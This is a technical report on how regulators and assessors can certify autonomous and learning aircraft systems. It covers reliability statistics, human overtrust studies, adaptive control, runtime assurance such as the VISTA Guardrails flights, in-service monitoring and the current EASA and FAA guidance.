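For the shorter period, the worst case is a flaw that causes a crash about once in 39,000 hours, which a year's flying by the 142 pilots would fail to reveal about half the time. For the longer period, the worst case is a much rarer flaw that the year's flying would almost certainly not reveal. The flying therefore adds almost nothing to the long-term claim, and the assessor's 90 percent confidence has to come from examining the design.

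Even these results may be too favourable, because they assume that each hour is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao found that this assumption can make reliability claims extremely optimistic (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022). In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they showed that a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. This makes more sense if successes come in long runs. For example, a squadron that flies all summer in clear desert air may have a perfect record because it has tested one easy condition thousands of times.

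### When people trust a machine that has failed

People do not always trust a system less after seeing it fail, although the argument so far has assumed that they do. In the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. Half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and the robot directed each person to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had come in through.

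Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes further trials, which brought the total to 42 people, most of them college students. In some trials, the robot broke down beforehand or pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions, and three left by the marked exit.

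The result comes from small groups. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has just got lost, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as 21 percent. The participants may also have suspected that the fire was part of the study. But in the 2015 experiment in a virtual building, a robot's wrong turns tended to discourage people from following it. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger may increase trust, and that people may feel less responsible for a decision when they share it with a robot.

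*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) summarises a later virtual experiment that produced more moderate results. People took part remotely. One kind of robot led them all the way to an exit, while others stood still and pointed the way to the next robot. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
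|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

The participants considered the robot's record: a mistake reduced the share who followed it from 75 to 60 percent. The style of guidance mattered much more, even though leading someone to an exit does not make the exit safer. Wagner also reports that people's recorded movements often conflict with what they say they did, which is a reason not to rely on interviews alone.

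It is uncertain how well such simulations predict behaviour in real emergencies. Wagner's laboratory got mixed results when it tried to confirm simulated findings with physical robots. In *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, however, people's choice of exit and their trust were much the same in virtual reality as in a matching physical building.

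People may also defer to a machine when they cannot tell whether it has failed. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Participants watched eight images flash past, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

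When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy dropped from 72 to 54 percent. They still used some judgement, because their accuracy would have dropped to about 46 percent if they had been equally likely to change right and wrong answers. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became 16 percent more confident on average, although its agreement carried no information.

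Deferring to a partner of unknown ability can be reasonable, especially for someone who is unsure. The participants who deferred had started out less confident than those who did not. The rise in confidence is more worrying for a certifier, because a trust survey after the mission could have found users satisfied with a robot that performed no better than chance.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, also by Holbrook and colleagues, describes a useful control for such studies. In a virtual shooting, some participants have a robot that gives bad advice, while others have one that shuts down when the shooting starts. The second group shows how many people would make poor choices without advice, so the researchers do not blame every poor choice on overtrust.

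Soldiers may be more sceptical than these volunteers. *Robots in the moral loop* reports a military field study in which participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral judgement, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is encouraging, but it shows only what participants said about their decisions, and people who defer to a machine may sincerely believe they reached the same conclusion themselves.

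### One unreliable drone among four

Laboratory studies have found a "pull-down" effect, in which one unreliable device reduces people's trust in the reliable devices around it. If pilots react the same way, a low trust score for one drone might reflect a fault in another.

Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones, and in four of the missions one drone made errors. The pilots had to report unusual behaviour and choose a drone to attack a ground target. The unreliable drone increased their workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three.

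Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Lyons said other researchers should repeat the study. Still, the result supports using experts' trust ratings as evidence about faults they can see. It does not extend to hidden faults, because the pilots were looking for errors that the researchers had made visible.

### What trust evidence can support

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, offers a way to decide where trust evidence belongs. Tate, who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

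- It dependably does its job well when people use it correctly.
- It dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people use it correctly.
- The people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly.

Tate distinguishes trustworthiness from operators' trust and from assurance, which is an authority's justified confidence that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Tate argues that developers cannot simply build trust into a machine, because trust also depends on training, experience and who is being asked to trust it. When American Airlines brought the redesigned Boeing 737 MAX back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife, the first officer's mother and the airline's president were on the first flight. That might have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

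Trust evidence is most useful for Tate's third condition. A car that needs its driver to take over suddenly after hours of boredom does not meet that condition, however good its software is. Similarly, a safety calculation for collision avoidance assumes that pilots follow a certain share of advisories. Trials and flight records can test that assumption, and if it is wrong, interviews can help explain why. Interviews can also reveal reasons for disuse that no test of the software would find, as they did with Auto-GCAS.

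Trust evidence can also help with the first two conditions by revealing faults. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a system has a fault that makes its display freeze in steep turns. If the fault exists, 2 percent of pilots would describe it, and if it doesn't, 0.1 percent would describe it by mistake. The assessor interviews one pilot, who describes the fault. The chance that it exists rises to about 17 percent, which is enough to justify an investigation. The same warning would be easy to miss in an average trust score, which would fall by less than 0.1 if three of 142 pilots lowered their rating from 6 to 2 on a seven-point scale.

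Once engineers reproduce a fault that a pilot complained about, they don't need to debate how much the pilot trusted the system. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than a complaint, for the same reason that a report of high trust is weaker.

An assurance case makes these limits explicit. Suppose an applicant claims that airline crews can safely use an emergency landing planner to choose a runway after their aircraft is damaged. A simple version of the case might include these supporting claims:

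| Claim | Main evidence | What trust evidence can add |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's software matches its specification | Code review, proofs and tests | Almost nothing |
| The planner seldom recommends an unsafe runway | Analysis and a large number of simulated emergencies | No direct support, but complaints may reveal bad recommendations |
| The planner warns the crew when its data are old or missing | Tests with deliberately faulty data | Reports of warnings that were missing or confusing |
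| Crews reject unsafe recommendations as often as the safety calculation assumes | Simulator trials with planted errors | Interviews about why crews accepted them, and scores if these predict acceptance |
| Crews consult the planner when it would help | Simulator trials and service records | Direct support, including reasons for ignoring it |

Good evidence about the crews cannot make up for missing evidence about the planner, because the risk also depends on how often the planner recommends an unsafe runway.

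The claims about crews also need evidence from outside the simulator. Tate cites studies of AI systems that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection rates, and some patients fared worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Pilots in a simulator trial could do the same.

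### Designing for high scores

If an authority gave credit for high trust scores, developers would have a reason to raise them, and making a machine more persuasive may be easier than making it safer. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people were more likely to follow a robot that gave explanations, even uninformative ones. In the second experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one, though both gave random advice.

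Persuasion is sometimes justified. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots use lights and forceful gestures to convey authority, because people often ignore alarms. But Wagner's first principle is that such a robot must do no harm, so developers should establish that its directions are safe before making it more commanding.

A developer could inflate trust scores without meaning to deceive anyone. A team that tests ten displays and keeps the one with the highest score may select the most persuasive display instead of the most informative one. If that display raises the probability of a high-trust report to 0.97 for both safe and flawed systems, a high score no longer helps an assessor tell them apart. The display may also discourage doubts and complaints that would have been more useful to the assessor.

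Tate considers explanations useful when they improve appropriate reliance or increase stakeholders' confidence in an assurance case's claims. The second criterion is too weak unless the added confidence is justified, because an explanation with no substance could also increase confidence. An authority could require developers to hand over users' written comments in full, so that it would see a pilot's description of a dangerous fault even if the average score was favourable.

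## How can approval cope with a system, or a user, that changes with use?

A test result covers one version of a system and the people who used it at the time. Approval depends on both staying much the same in service, but with autonomous systems they may not. A component may keep learning in flight, a developer may retrain a model and issue a new version, or pilots may change their habits while the equipment stays the same. Each change weakens a different part of the original evidence.

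| What changes | Evidence it undermines | Evidence that mostly survives |
|---|---|---|
| A component learns in flight | Tests of how the system responds to given inputs, and flying hours pooled across a fleet | Proofs that cover everything the component could learn |
| A developer retrains a model and reissues it | Test results and service records for the old version, and trials of how crews handle its errors | The list of hazards, the requirements and the test scenarios |
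| Users' habits shift | Trust scores, and trials of how often crews accept or reject advice | Tests and proofs that concern only the equipment |

Learning in flight especially weakens the evidence from service records. In the earlier example, 142 pilots flew 28,400 hours without a failure, which showed that the system failed less often than about once in 9,500 hours. If each pilot's aircraft had learned separately, each would have only its own 200 hours, enough to show that it failed less often than about once in 67 hours. The pooled hours would still be evidence about the learning method, but not about what a particular aircraft had learned.

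### Why adaptive flight control was hard to certify

An adaptive flight controller changes its own settings when an aircraft stops responding as expected, for example after damage to a wing. Jacklin (2008) reported in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that controllers that learn had not reached commercial service after five decades of research, and gave certification as the reason. Aircraft used only a partial version, gain scheduling, in which engineers work out settings for different flight conditions in advance and the computer selects among them.

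Flight tests suggested that the learning itself could work. NASA fitted a modified F-15 with a neural network and simulated damage by making the aircraft less stable or freezing one of its stabilators, the moving surfaces at the tail. Bosworth reported in slides for NASA that the network's settings moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not disrupt the learning. The safety system disconnected the network only when pilots made very aggressive inputs.

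With a frozen stabilator, however, adaptation made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's mistimed corrections keep making the motion worse. Bosworth noted that the pilot's adaptation interacted with the system's. Each was learning to fly the damaged aircraft while the other's behavior was changing. A simulated pilot that always reacts the same way might not reveal this problem.

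NASA engineers improved the network and later tried simpler designs on an F/A-18. In ten research flights in 2011, NASA found that a much simpler controller improved handling about as much as the F-15's had. A certifier would have less to verify in such a controller. But NASA also found several more ways in which pilot and controller could work against each other, along with design changes to fix them.

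Adaptive systems were hard to certify mainly because of the test methods. Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013), in *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, point out that testing under DO-178B and DO-178C, the software guidance for airborne systems, assumes that software does not adapt. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a later report for the FAA, gives two reasons why adaptive software is difficult to test. Testers cannot try every learned setting, because the settings can take infinitely many values. They also cannot be sure what the correct output is, because it depends on what the controller has learned, which they cannot observe.

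Suppose a test gives a controller a roll error of 5 degrees. A fixed controller that doubles the error must command 10 degrees of aileron, and any other command indicates a fault. If an adaptive controller may multiply the error by 1.5 to 3, the correct command could be anywhere from 7.5 to 15 degrees. A test that accepts that whole range would miss a fault that produces 14 degrees when the correct command is 8.

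Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want developers to rely more on mathematical analysis and simulation, and less on testing. They would start with requirements for the whole system, such as these:

- The learning must be stable and settle on good settings within a known time.
- The controller must learn only when the aircraft's movements contain useful information. In smooth cruise it might otherwise adapt to sensor noise.
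- Control must pass smoothly between the conventional and adaptive controllers.
- Monitors must check in flight that the assumptions behind the proofs still hold.

The last requirement matters because a proof of stability may assume, for example, that the aircraft's response is proportional to the control input, and damage may make that false. Wilkinson and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their approach, which is that nobody knew how to divide the possible learned states into a manageable number of classes, or how to measure how many of them a set of tests had covered.

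### Freezing, retesting and limits on learning

The simplest remedy is to stop the learning before approval. A developer trains the model on the ground, locks its settings and submits it like other software, so the aircraft flies with the same version that passed the tests. This gives up the main benefit of adaptive control, because a locked controller cannot adjust to damage that nobody anticipated in training.

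Freezing a model also does not show that it learned the right thing. The code may run a neural network exactly as its designers specified, even though the network has learned to respond wrongly to some kinds of damage. And a frozen model can become outdated. In *GURU*, a paper on their company's automation system, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently once the leaves change colour.

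Developers will therefore want to retrain models, and an authority could require new tests each time. Current practice for aircraft changes starts with analyzing how the change affects the original safety assessment. That works well when engineers can trace the effects of a change through the code. But retraining may alter thousands of settings, which makes it much harder to show that any earlier result still applies.

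A matching overall score is weak evidence that two versions are equivalent. Suppose the old version of a landing planner gives bad advice in 20 of 1,000 test emergencies. The new version also fails in 20, but 15 of those are cases the old one handled correctly. Both score 98 percent, but crews who have learned when to be careful with the old version will now be careful in many of the wrong cases. Testers would need to compare the versions case by case, and repeat the crew trials if the two fail in different cases.

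*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving version numbers to a component's specifications as well as to its model. The specifications state the conditions in which the component should work and what its outputs should satisfy. The developer would update them along with the model, its training data and the evidence from service. An authority could also label each test result with the version tested, so that nobody mistakes a result from an old version for evidence about the new one.

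A compromise between freezing a system and letting it learn freely is to approve a range for each learned setting in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that requirements specify when learning may begin, what values each setting may take, and what the system must do if a setting leaves its range. The system could then adapt within those ranges without a new application for approval.

It is difficult to show that the whole range is safe. A controller with ten settings has 1,024 combinations of their highest and lowest values alone, and a fault could also lie between those values, so the case for safety has to rest on analysis. A narrow range is easier to analyse but less useful. If the approved range for a setting ends at 1.2 and a damaged aircraft needs 1.5, the controller will stop adapting at 1.2, when further adaptation would help most.

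### Licensing a machine in stages

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier et al., 2016) proposes treating approval more like a driving licence. A driving licence permits a person to drive certain vehicles on public roads, based on evidence such as age, training, a road test and a driving record. It does not prove that the person will never crash. A machine's licence would specify its missions, the environments it may operate in and how people will use it. It would often cover a team of people and machines.

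Their main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High winds make it harder for the drone to follow its path and judge its speed, and obstacles make those errors more dangerous. The first licence might therefore allow only flights in light winds over flat ground. Later licences could allow stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and the last would allow general use. Leaving the combination until last is sensible, because a drone that can handle wind and obstacles separately may still fail when it meets them together.

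The evidence for each stage could include proofs, test results, earlier approvals of related claims and the drone's record in similar conditions. Tate and colleagues also propose that testers build "normative oracles", which compare what a system does with an independent standard of good behaviour. They describe the parts of an oracle as an answer key, a grader and a score. Testers can build an oracle without knowing the best decision in advance. For example, choosing a path across rough ground is difficult, but it is easy to see afterwards that a vehicle got stuck.

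Developers sometimes build such a check into the system and then need a new independent check. Tate and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 787, whose developers turned a test for misaligned transponder data into part of the routine that corrected the misalignment. They set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long recovery took.

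A system that learns would need its licence renewed. Testers would repeat tests at intervals, after particular events, or both. The new licence might cover more situations than the old one, or different ones. If it covered fewer, the operator might be able to reset the system to its state when it first entered service. But crews used to the newer behaviour would then have to adjust again, and trials with crews who had never seen that behaviour might not predict how the experienced crews would respond.

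The comparison with human pilots has two other weaknesses. First, a supervisor who takes over early may prevent the failures that the supervised flights should reveal, so an assessor should count each takeover as a failure unless a review shows that the system would have coped. Even 1,000 independent flights without a takeover would show only that the system needs intervention on fewer than about one flight in 330. Second, examiners can approve a human driver after one short road test because they already know a great deal about people, but they don't know as much about a new machine.

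Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that test methods were not good enough to support fielding autonomous systems that learn. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, recommended a similar cycle of repeated tests and continuing checks on trustworthiness. It also acknowledged that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems were not yet comprehensive or mature. For civil systems, NASA's *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* describes an established route to certification for conventional software, but finds it unclear whether one exists for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

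### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance gives engineers a way to use a component they cannot fully verify. They place it under the control of a simpler system that they can verify, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. It works as follows:

1. Engineers define a safety boundary, such as a minimum altitude.
2. A monitor repeatedly measures the aircraft's state and works out whether a simple fallback manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft inside the boundary.
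3. While the answer is a comfortable yes, the complex component flies the aircraft.
4. When the margin runs out, a switch gives control to the fallback.
5. Once the aircraft is safe again, control can return to the complex component.

Auto-GCAS follows the same pattern, with a human pilot in place of the complex component. This pattern is attractive for certification because developers could retrain the complex component without verifying the monitor and fallback again.

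The risk may still change. Suppose a component takes the aircraft toward the boundary once in 100 flying hours, and the protection fails once in 10,000 attempts. The aircraft would then cross the boundary about once in a million hours. If a retrained version took the aircraft toward the boundary ten times as often, the aircraft would cross it about once in 100,000 hours, even though the protection is the same. Operators would also see ten times as many interventions.

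### The VISTA flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of Guardrails, a runtime assurance system. Guardrails uses control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a system inside a safe set of states. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew it on VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a controller using this method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

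A safety function *h* converts each limit into a number that must not fall below zero:

*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

Here *x* is the state of the aircraft, including its position, altitude, attitude and roll rate. For an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, *h* is the altitude minus 18,700. When there are several limits, the system uses the smallest value of *h*.

An aircraft can satisfy this condition and still be doomed to break it. Suppose it is 300 feet above the floor and descending so fast that it needs 400 feet to level off. Guardrails therefore predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, began immediately. It takes the lowest value of *h* along that path and checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can safely maintain. The smaller of these two results is a second function, *h*ᵢ, and the system has to maintain:

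*h*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0

In this example *h* is 300 but *h*ᵢ is −100 or lower, so the system should have acted earlier.

Guardrails blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly from one to the other:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The weight *λ* equals e^(−*βh*ᵢ) inside the safe region and reaches 1 at its edge, where the backup has full control. The constant *β* determines how close to the edge the system starts to act. If *β* is 0.01 per foot, *λ* is less than 0.01 with 500 feet of margin and about 0.37 with 100 feet. At 100 feet, a pilot command of 0.5 g and a backup command of 1.5 g would combine to give about 0.87 g.

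During five flights, the pilots deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The aircraft exceeded the limit by only fractions of a g |
| Floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, but oscillated gently near the floor |
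| Geofence, a boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
| Geofence and floor | Flew at the geofence with the nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and g-limits | Challenged the limits several times, in one test over ten minutes | The aircraft respected the geofence and floor, with slight g overshoots |

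Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes. This is strong evidence that the method can work on a real fighter, because a pilot trying to break a limit is a demanding test. But it doesn't show that failures are rare. Even if the scenarios had been independent, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent. And because a human flew every test, the flights did not show how Guardrails would handle an AI pilot, which might approach the limits in other ways.

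For the g-limit, Guardrails capped the command at 4 g rather than using the barrier method. The aircraft overshot because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. The safety guarantee therefore applies to the aircraft only as far as the model is accurate.

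### Bad data, wrong boundaries and unwanted interventions

A monitor can act only on the information it receives. If the altimeter reads 300 feet too high, the system could let the aircraft sink 300 feet below the floor while the calculated value of *h* stays positive. The problem is worse when a neural network interprets camera images for the monitor. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions can corrupt the information the monitor relies on, and recommend that components report when their outputs are uncertain or they are working poorly.

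A learned model's confidence in its decisions cannot replace an independent check. Grosvenor and colleagues explain that a model may be wrong while reporting high confidence in conditions it has never encountered, and that its estimate of its own reliability has the same blind spots as its decisions.

The boundary may also be wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for monitors written in Copilot, a language NASA uses for experimental vehicles. Engineers have to validate that the monitor enforces the property they intended, and verify that the code does what the monitor's definition requires.

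One of their examples is a thermostat that turns on the heating when the average of the last five temperature readings falls below 18 °C. If the temperature drops from 19.5 to 15 °C between readings, the average is 18.6 after one reading at the new temperature and 17.7 after two, so the heating comes on only after the second reading. The delay is harmless in a house, but a similar monitor in an aircraft could react too late even if its code were correct.

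A monitor's compiled code may have faults too. Scott and colleagues built a tool that checks, by automatic proof, whether the compiled code matches the monitor's definition. They found several faults in Copilot itself, and its developers have since fixed them. In one, the compiled code gave the sign of zero as 1 when the definition gave 0. Some others involved unsafe use of memory. The team built the tool in just under a year, so this kind of checking is practical for small monitors.

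Unwanted interventions can make users reject a system that works. Near the altitude floor, Guardrails began to act relatively far from the limit. Its designers could let it act later, or make it push back harder to stop the oscillation, but pushing back harder would leave the pilot with less control. They tuned the backup turn using pilots' comments on how the system felt, but the published results include neither a nuisance rate nor a measure of trust.

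As with the Auto-GCAS nuisance budget, a wider safety margin allows for worse sensors and a less accurate model, but it also causes more interventions. If pilots respond by switching the system off, the wider margin could make flying less safe.

### How trust and skill change in service

Pilots' trust also changes while they use a system, but researchers have seldom followed the same pilots for long. The Auto-GCAS test pilots reported from memory that their trust rose with experience until it nearly matched their view of the system's capability. In Lee and Moray's simulated process plant, operators' trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually, but in Robinette's virtual building, a well-timed apology restored trust in the guide robot at once.

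A simple invented model shows how much a trust score can depend on recent events. Trust ranges from 0 to 1. Each good flight closes a tenth of the gap to 1, and each failure removes 40 percent of the current level. A pilot's trust of 0.90 drops to 0.54 after one failure and takes 11 good flights to get back above 0.85. If the system fails once in 1,000 flights, a survey on an ordinary day will almost always find a score close to 1, but a survey just after a failure would find a much lower one.

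Long periods without a failure can also lead to complacency. Lyons and colleagues note that investigators have blamed many prominent aviation accidents on overreliance on technology such as the autopilot, which can leave pilots unaware of what the aircraft is doing. A trust survey might miss growing complacency, as the comparison of novice and experienced F-16 pilots suggested.

Flight instructors see early signs of this in training. *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation* (Bender, Hayden and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with four instructors and seven trainee pilots, all men aged 19 to 27. The instructors said that students relied too much on automation and became complacent, and that some thought they could "sit back and relax". The instructors responded by emphasising manual flying and teaching students to "aviate, navigate, communicate, and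 automate", in that order.

The trainees were more optimistic. They felt ready to fly by hand when necessary, and six of the seven said they would disconnect the automation if it gave them trouble. Nobody tested their manual flying, so the study cannot show whether the instructors or the trainees were right. Each person also gave only one interview, so it cannot show whether skill declined. To measure a decline, researchers would have to test the same pilots' manual flying at the start and again after a year or more of flying with the automation.

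Skill loss could increase reliance without changing trust. Lee and Moray proposed that reliance also depends on self-confidence. If so, a pilot who becomes less confident at flying by hand may leave the automation on more often but give it the same trust score as before. The skill loss would matter most in a system whose fallback is to hand control to the pilot.

### Why a trust score expires

Changes in users and machines can also combine, as the earlier formula for the landing planner can show. Suppose pilots at approval accept 60 percent of bad recommendations and reject 10 percent of good ones. After a year of mostly good advice, they accept 90 percent of the bad ones and reject 2 percent of the good ones. One in ten of their own choices is unsafe, both at approval and a year later.

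| Pilots' habits | Planner wrong in 2% of emergencies | Planner wrong in 5% of emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| At approval | 2.2% unsafe choices | 4.0% unsafe choices |
| A year later | 2.0% unsafe choices | 4.7% unsafe choices |

With the original planner, the new habits are slightly safer because the pilots reject good advice less often. If the developer then issues a worse version, or conditions change so that the planner makes more mistakes, the same habits become more dangerous than the old ones. Pilots whose trust was based on the original version would have no immediate reason to adjust that trust.

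A trust score taken at approval therefore applies only to the software version, the pilots and the experience that produced it. It should include these details and an expiry date. A major software update, a new group of users or a serious failure should make it expire early.

### Monitoring in service

Tate and colleagues suggest that a monitor could detect when a system's decisions increasingly depart from the standard of good behaviour, and trigger a recall of that machine. An operator could extend the idea to users by recording what crews do as well as what the system does. The following signals would be practical triggers for new tests:

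| Signal in service | What may have changed | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor intervenes more often | The model, its surroundings or the way pilots fly | The component it guards, in the conditions where it intervened |
| A learned setting stays at its limit | The aircraft, perhaps through wear or damage | The controller, and whether the approved range is still suitable |
| Crews accept almost every recommendation or check much less | The crews' habits | Acceptance of planted errors in a simulator |
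| Crews switch the system off more often | The nuisance rate or the crews' trust | The nuisance rate, followed by interviews |
| Crews respond slowly when the automation hands back control | Attention or manual skill | Takeovers and manual flying in a simulator |

The way pilots fly belongs in the first row because protection may encourage some of them to fly lower, as the debate over the Auto-GCAS chevrons showed.

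Each trigger needs a threshold that accounts for how much the signal varies by chance. Suppose the approval assumed four interventions per 1,000 flying hours, and the operator investigates any 1,000-hour period with ten or more. If the rate hasn't changed, fewer than one period in 100 will cause a false alarm. But if the rate has doubled, a single period has only a 28 percent chance of triggering an investigation, and the chance that at least one of four periods will do so is about 74 percent. A threshold of eight would catch the doubling in 55 percent of periods, but would cause a false alarm in about one period in 20 if the rate hadn't changed.

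Some events, such as resolution advisories, may be too rare in a fleet to show a trend, so an airline would have to test its pilots' responses to them in regular simulator sessions. It could also give the pilots a trust questionnaire at each session and compare each pilot's scores over time. If an update changes which mistakes a system makes but the pilots' scores and behaviour stay the same, they may not have noticed the change, and the airline should retrain them before they encounter the new mistakes in flight.

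## What do civil aviation regulators accept today?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the FAA has final rules for aircraft components that learn from data. Both consider such components case by case, beginning with functions whose failure would do little harm, and both expect the developer to freeze the model before approval.

### Where the rules stand

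EASA's main guidance is its *Concept Paper* Issue 02 of March 2024. EASA calls it a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, but applicants can use it until formal rules exist. It sorts AI systems into three levels. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes the decisions and takes the actions. One of EASA's examples is an aid that suggests where to divert, as NASA's landing planner does. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human involvement.

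Formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025, when EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" that respond to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that it was the first of two proposals, and that the second, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still presented the 2025 notice as a proposal and listed no second one.

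EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the proposal adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the FAA with its European counterpart from the viewpoint of manufacturers. The European regulator wrote general guidance first, while the FAA prefers to learn from real applications. The FAA agrees with each company on how to show compliance and records the agreement in an "issue paper". Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals are to cover only learned AI.

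Both authorities hope to use ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The standard has been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, along with a separate report on human factors. In November 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues said it was still in development.

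### What a learned component has to show

The usual software tests work badly on neural networks. For the most critical conventional programs, testers check that their tests exercise every part of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that almost any input exercises every part of a neural network, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage while revealing very little.

EASA therefore wants "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and the training. The table shows the main demands, with invented examples for a landing planner that uses a learned model.

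| Area | What EASA expects | Example for a landing planner |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Accurate, complete and representative of the intended conditions | The data include icing, short runways and damaged wings |
| Training | Done before flight, with a record of how each version was made | An investigator can trace a bad recommendation to the data behind that version |
| Verification | Good results on independent data, a quantified limit on error, and stability when inputs change slightly | A one-knot change in the wind does not reverse the ranking without a good reason |
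| Operating limits | A definition of the conditions in which the performance is guaranteed | The approval excludes kinds of damage that the data do not cover |
| Monitoring | Checks that inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits | The planner warns the crew that it has no basis for ranking runways after this kind of damage |

A limit on error has to cover cases the model has never seen. One simple way to calculate it, which EASA does not prescribe, uses Hoeffding's inequality. With 95 percent confidence:

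true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent test cases. A model that is wrong in 1 percent of 10,000 cases has a true error rate of at most about 2.2 percent. Reducing the added margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million cases. The result holds only if the test cases resemble those in service, which is why regulators pay close attention to data and operating limits.

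EASA doubts that applicants can yet meet all its objectives for the most critical functions. It will initially refuse learned components at software levels A and B, the two highest, which leaves level C, for failures with major effects, and below. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D, for minor effects. Designers also cannot use a backup elsewhere in the system to justify a lower level for a learned component.

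The FAA puts more weight on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects requirements for six characteristics:

- the precision of the outputs
- behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions
- expected error
- level of confidence
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

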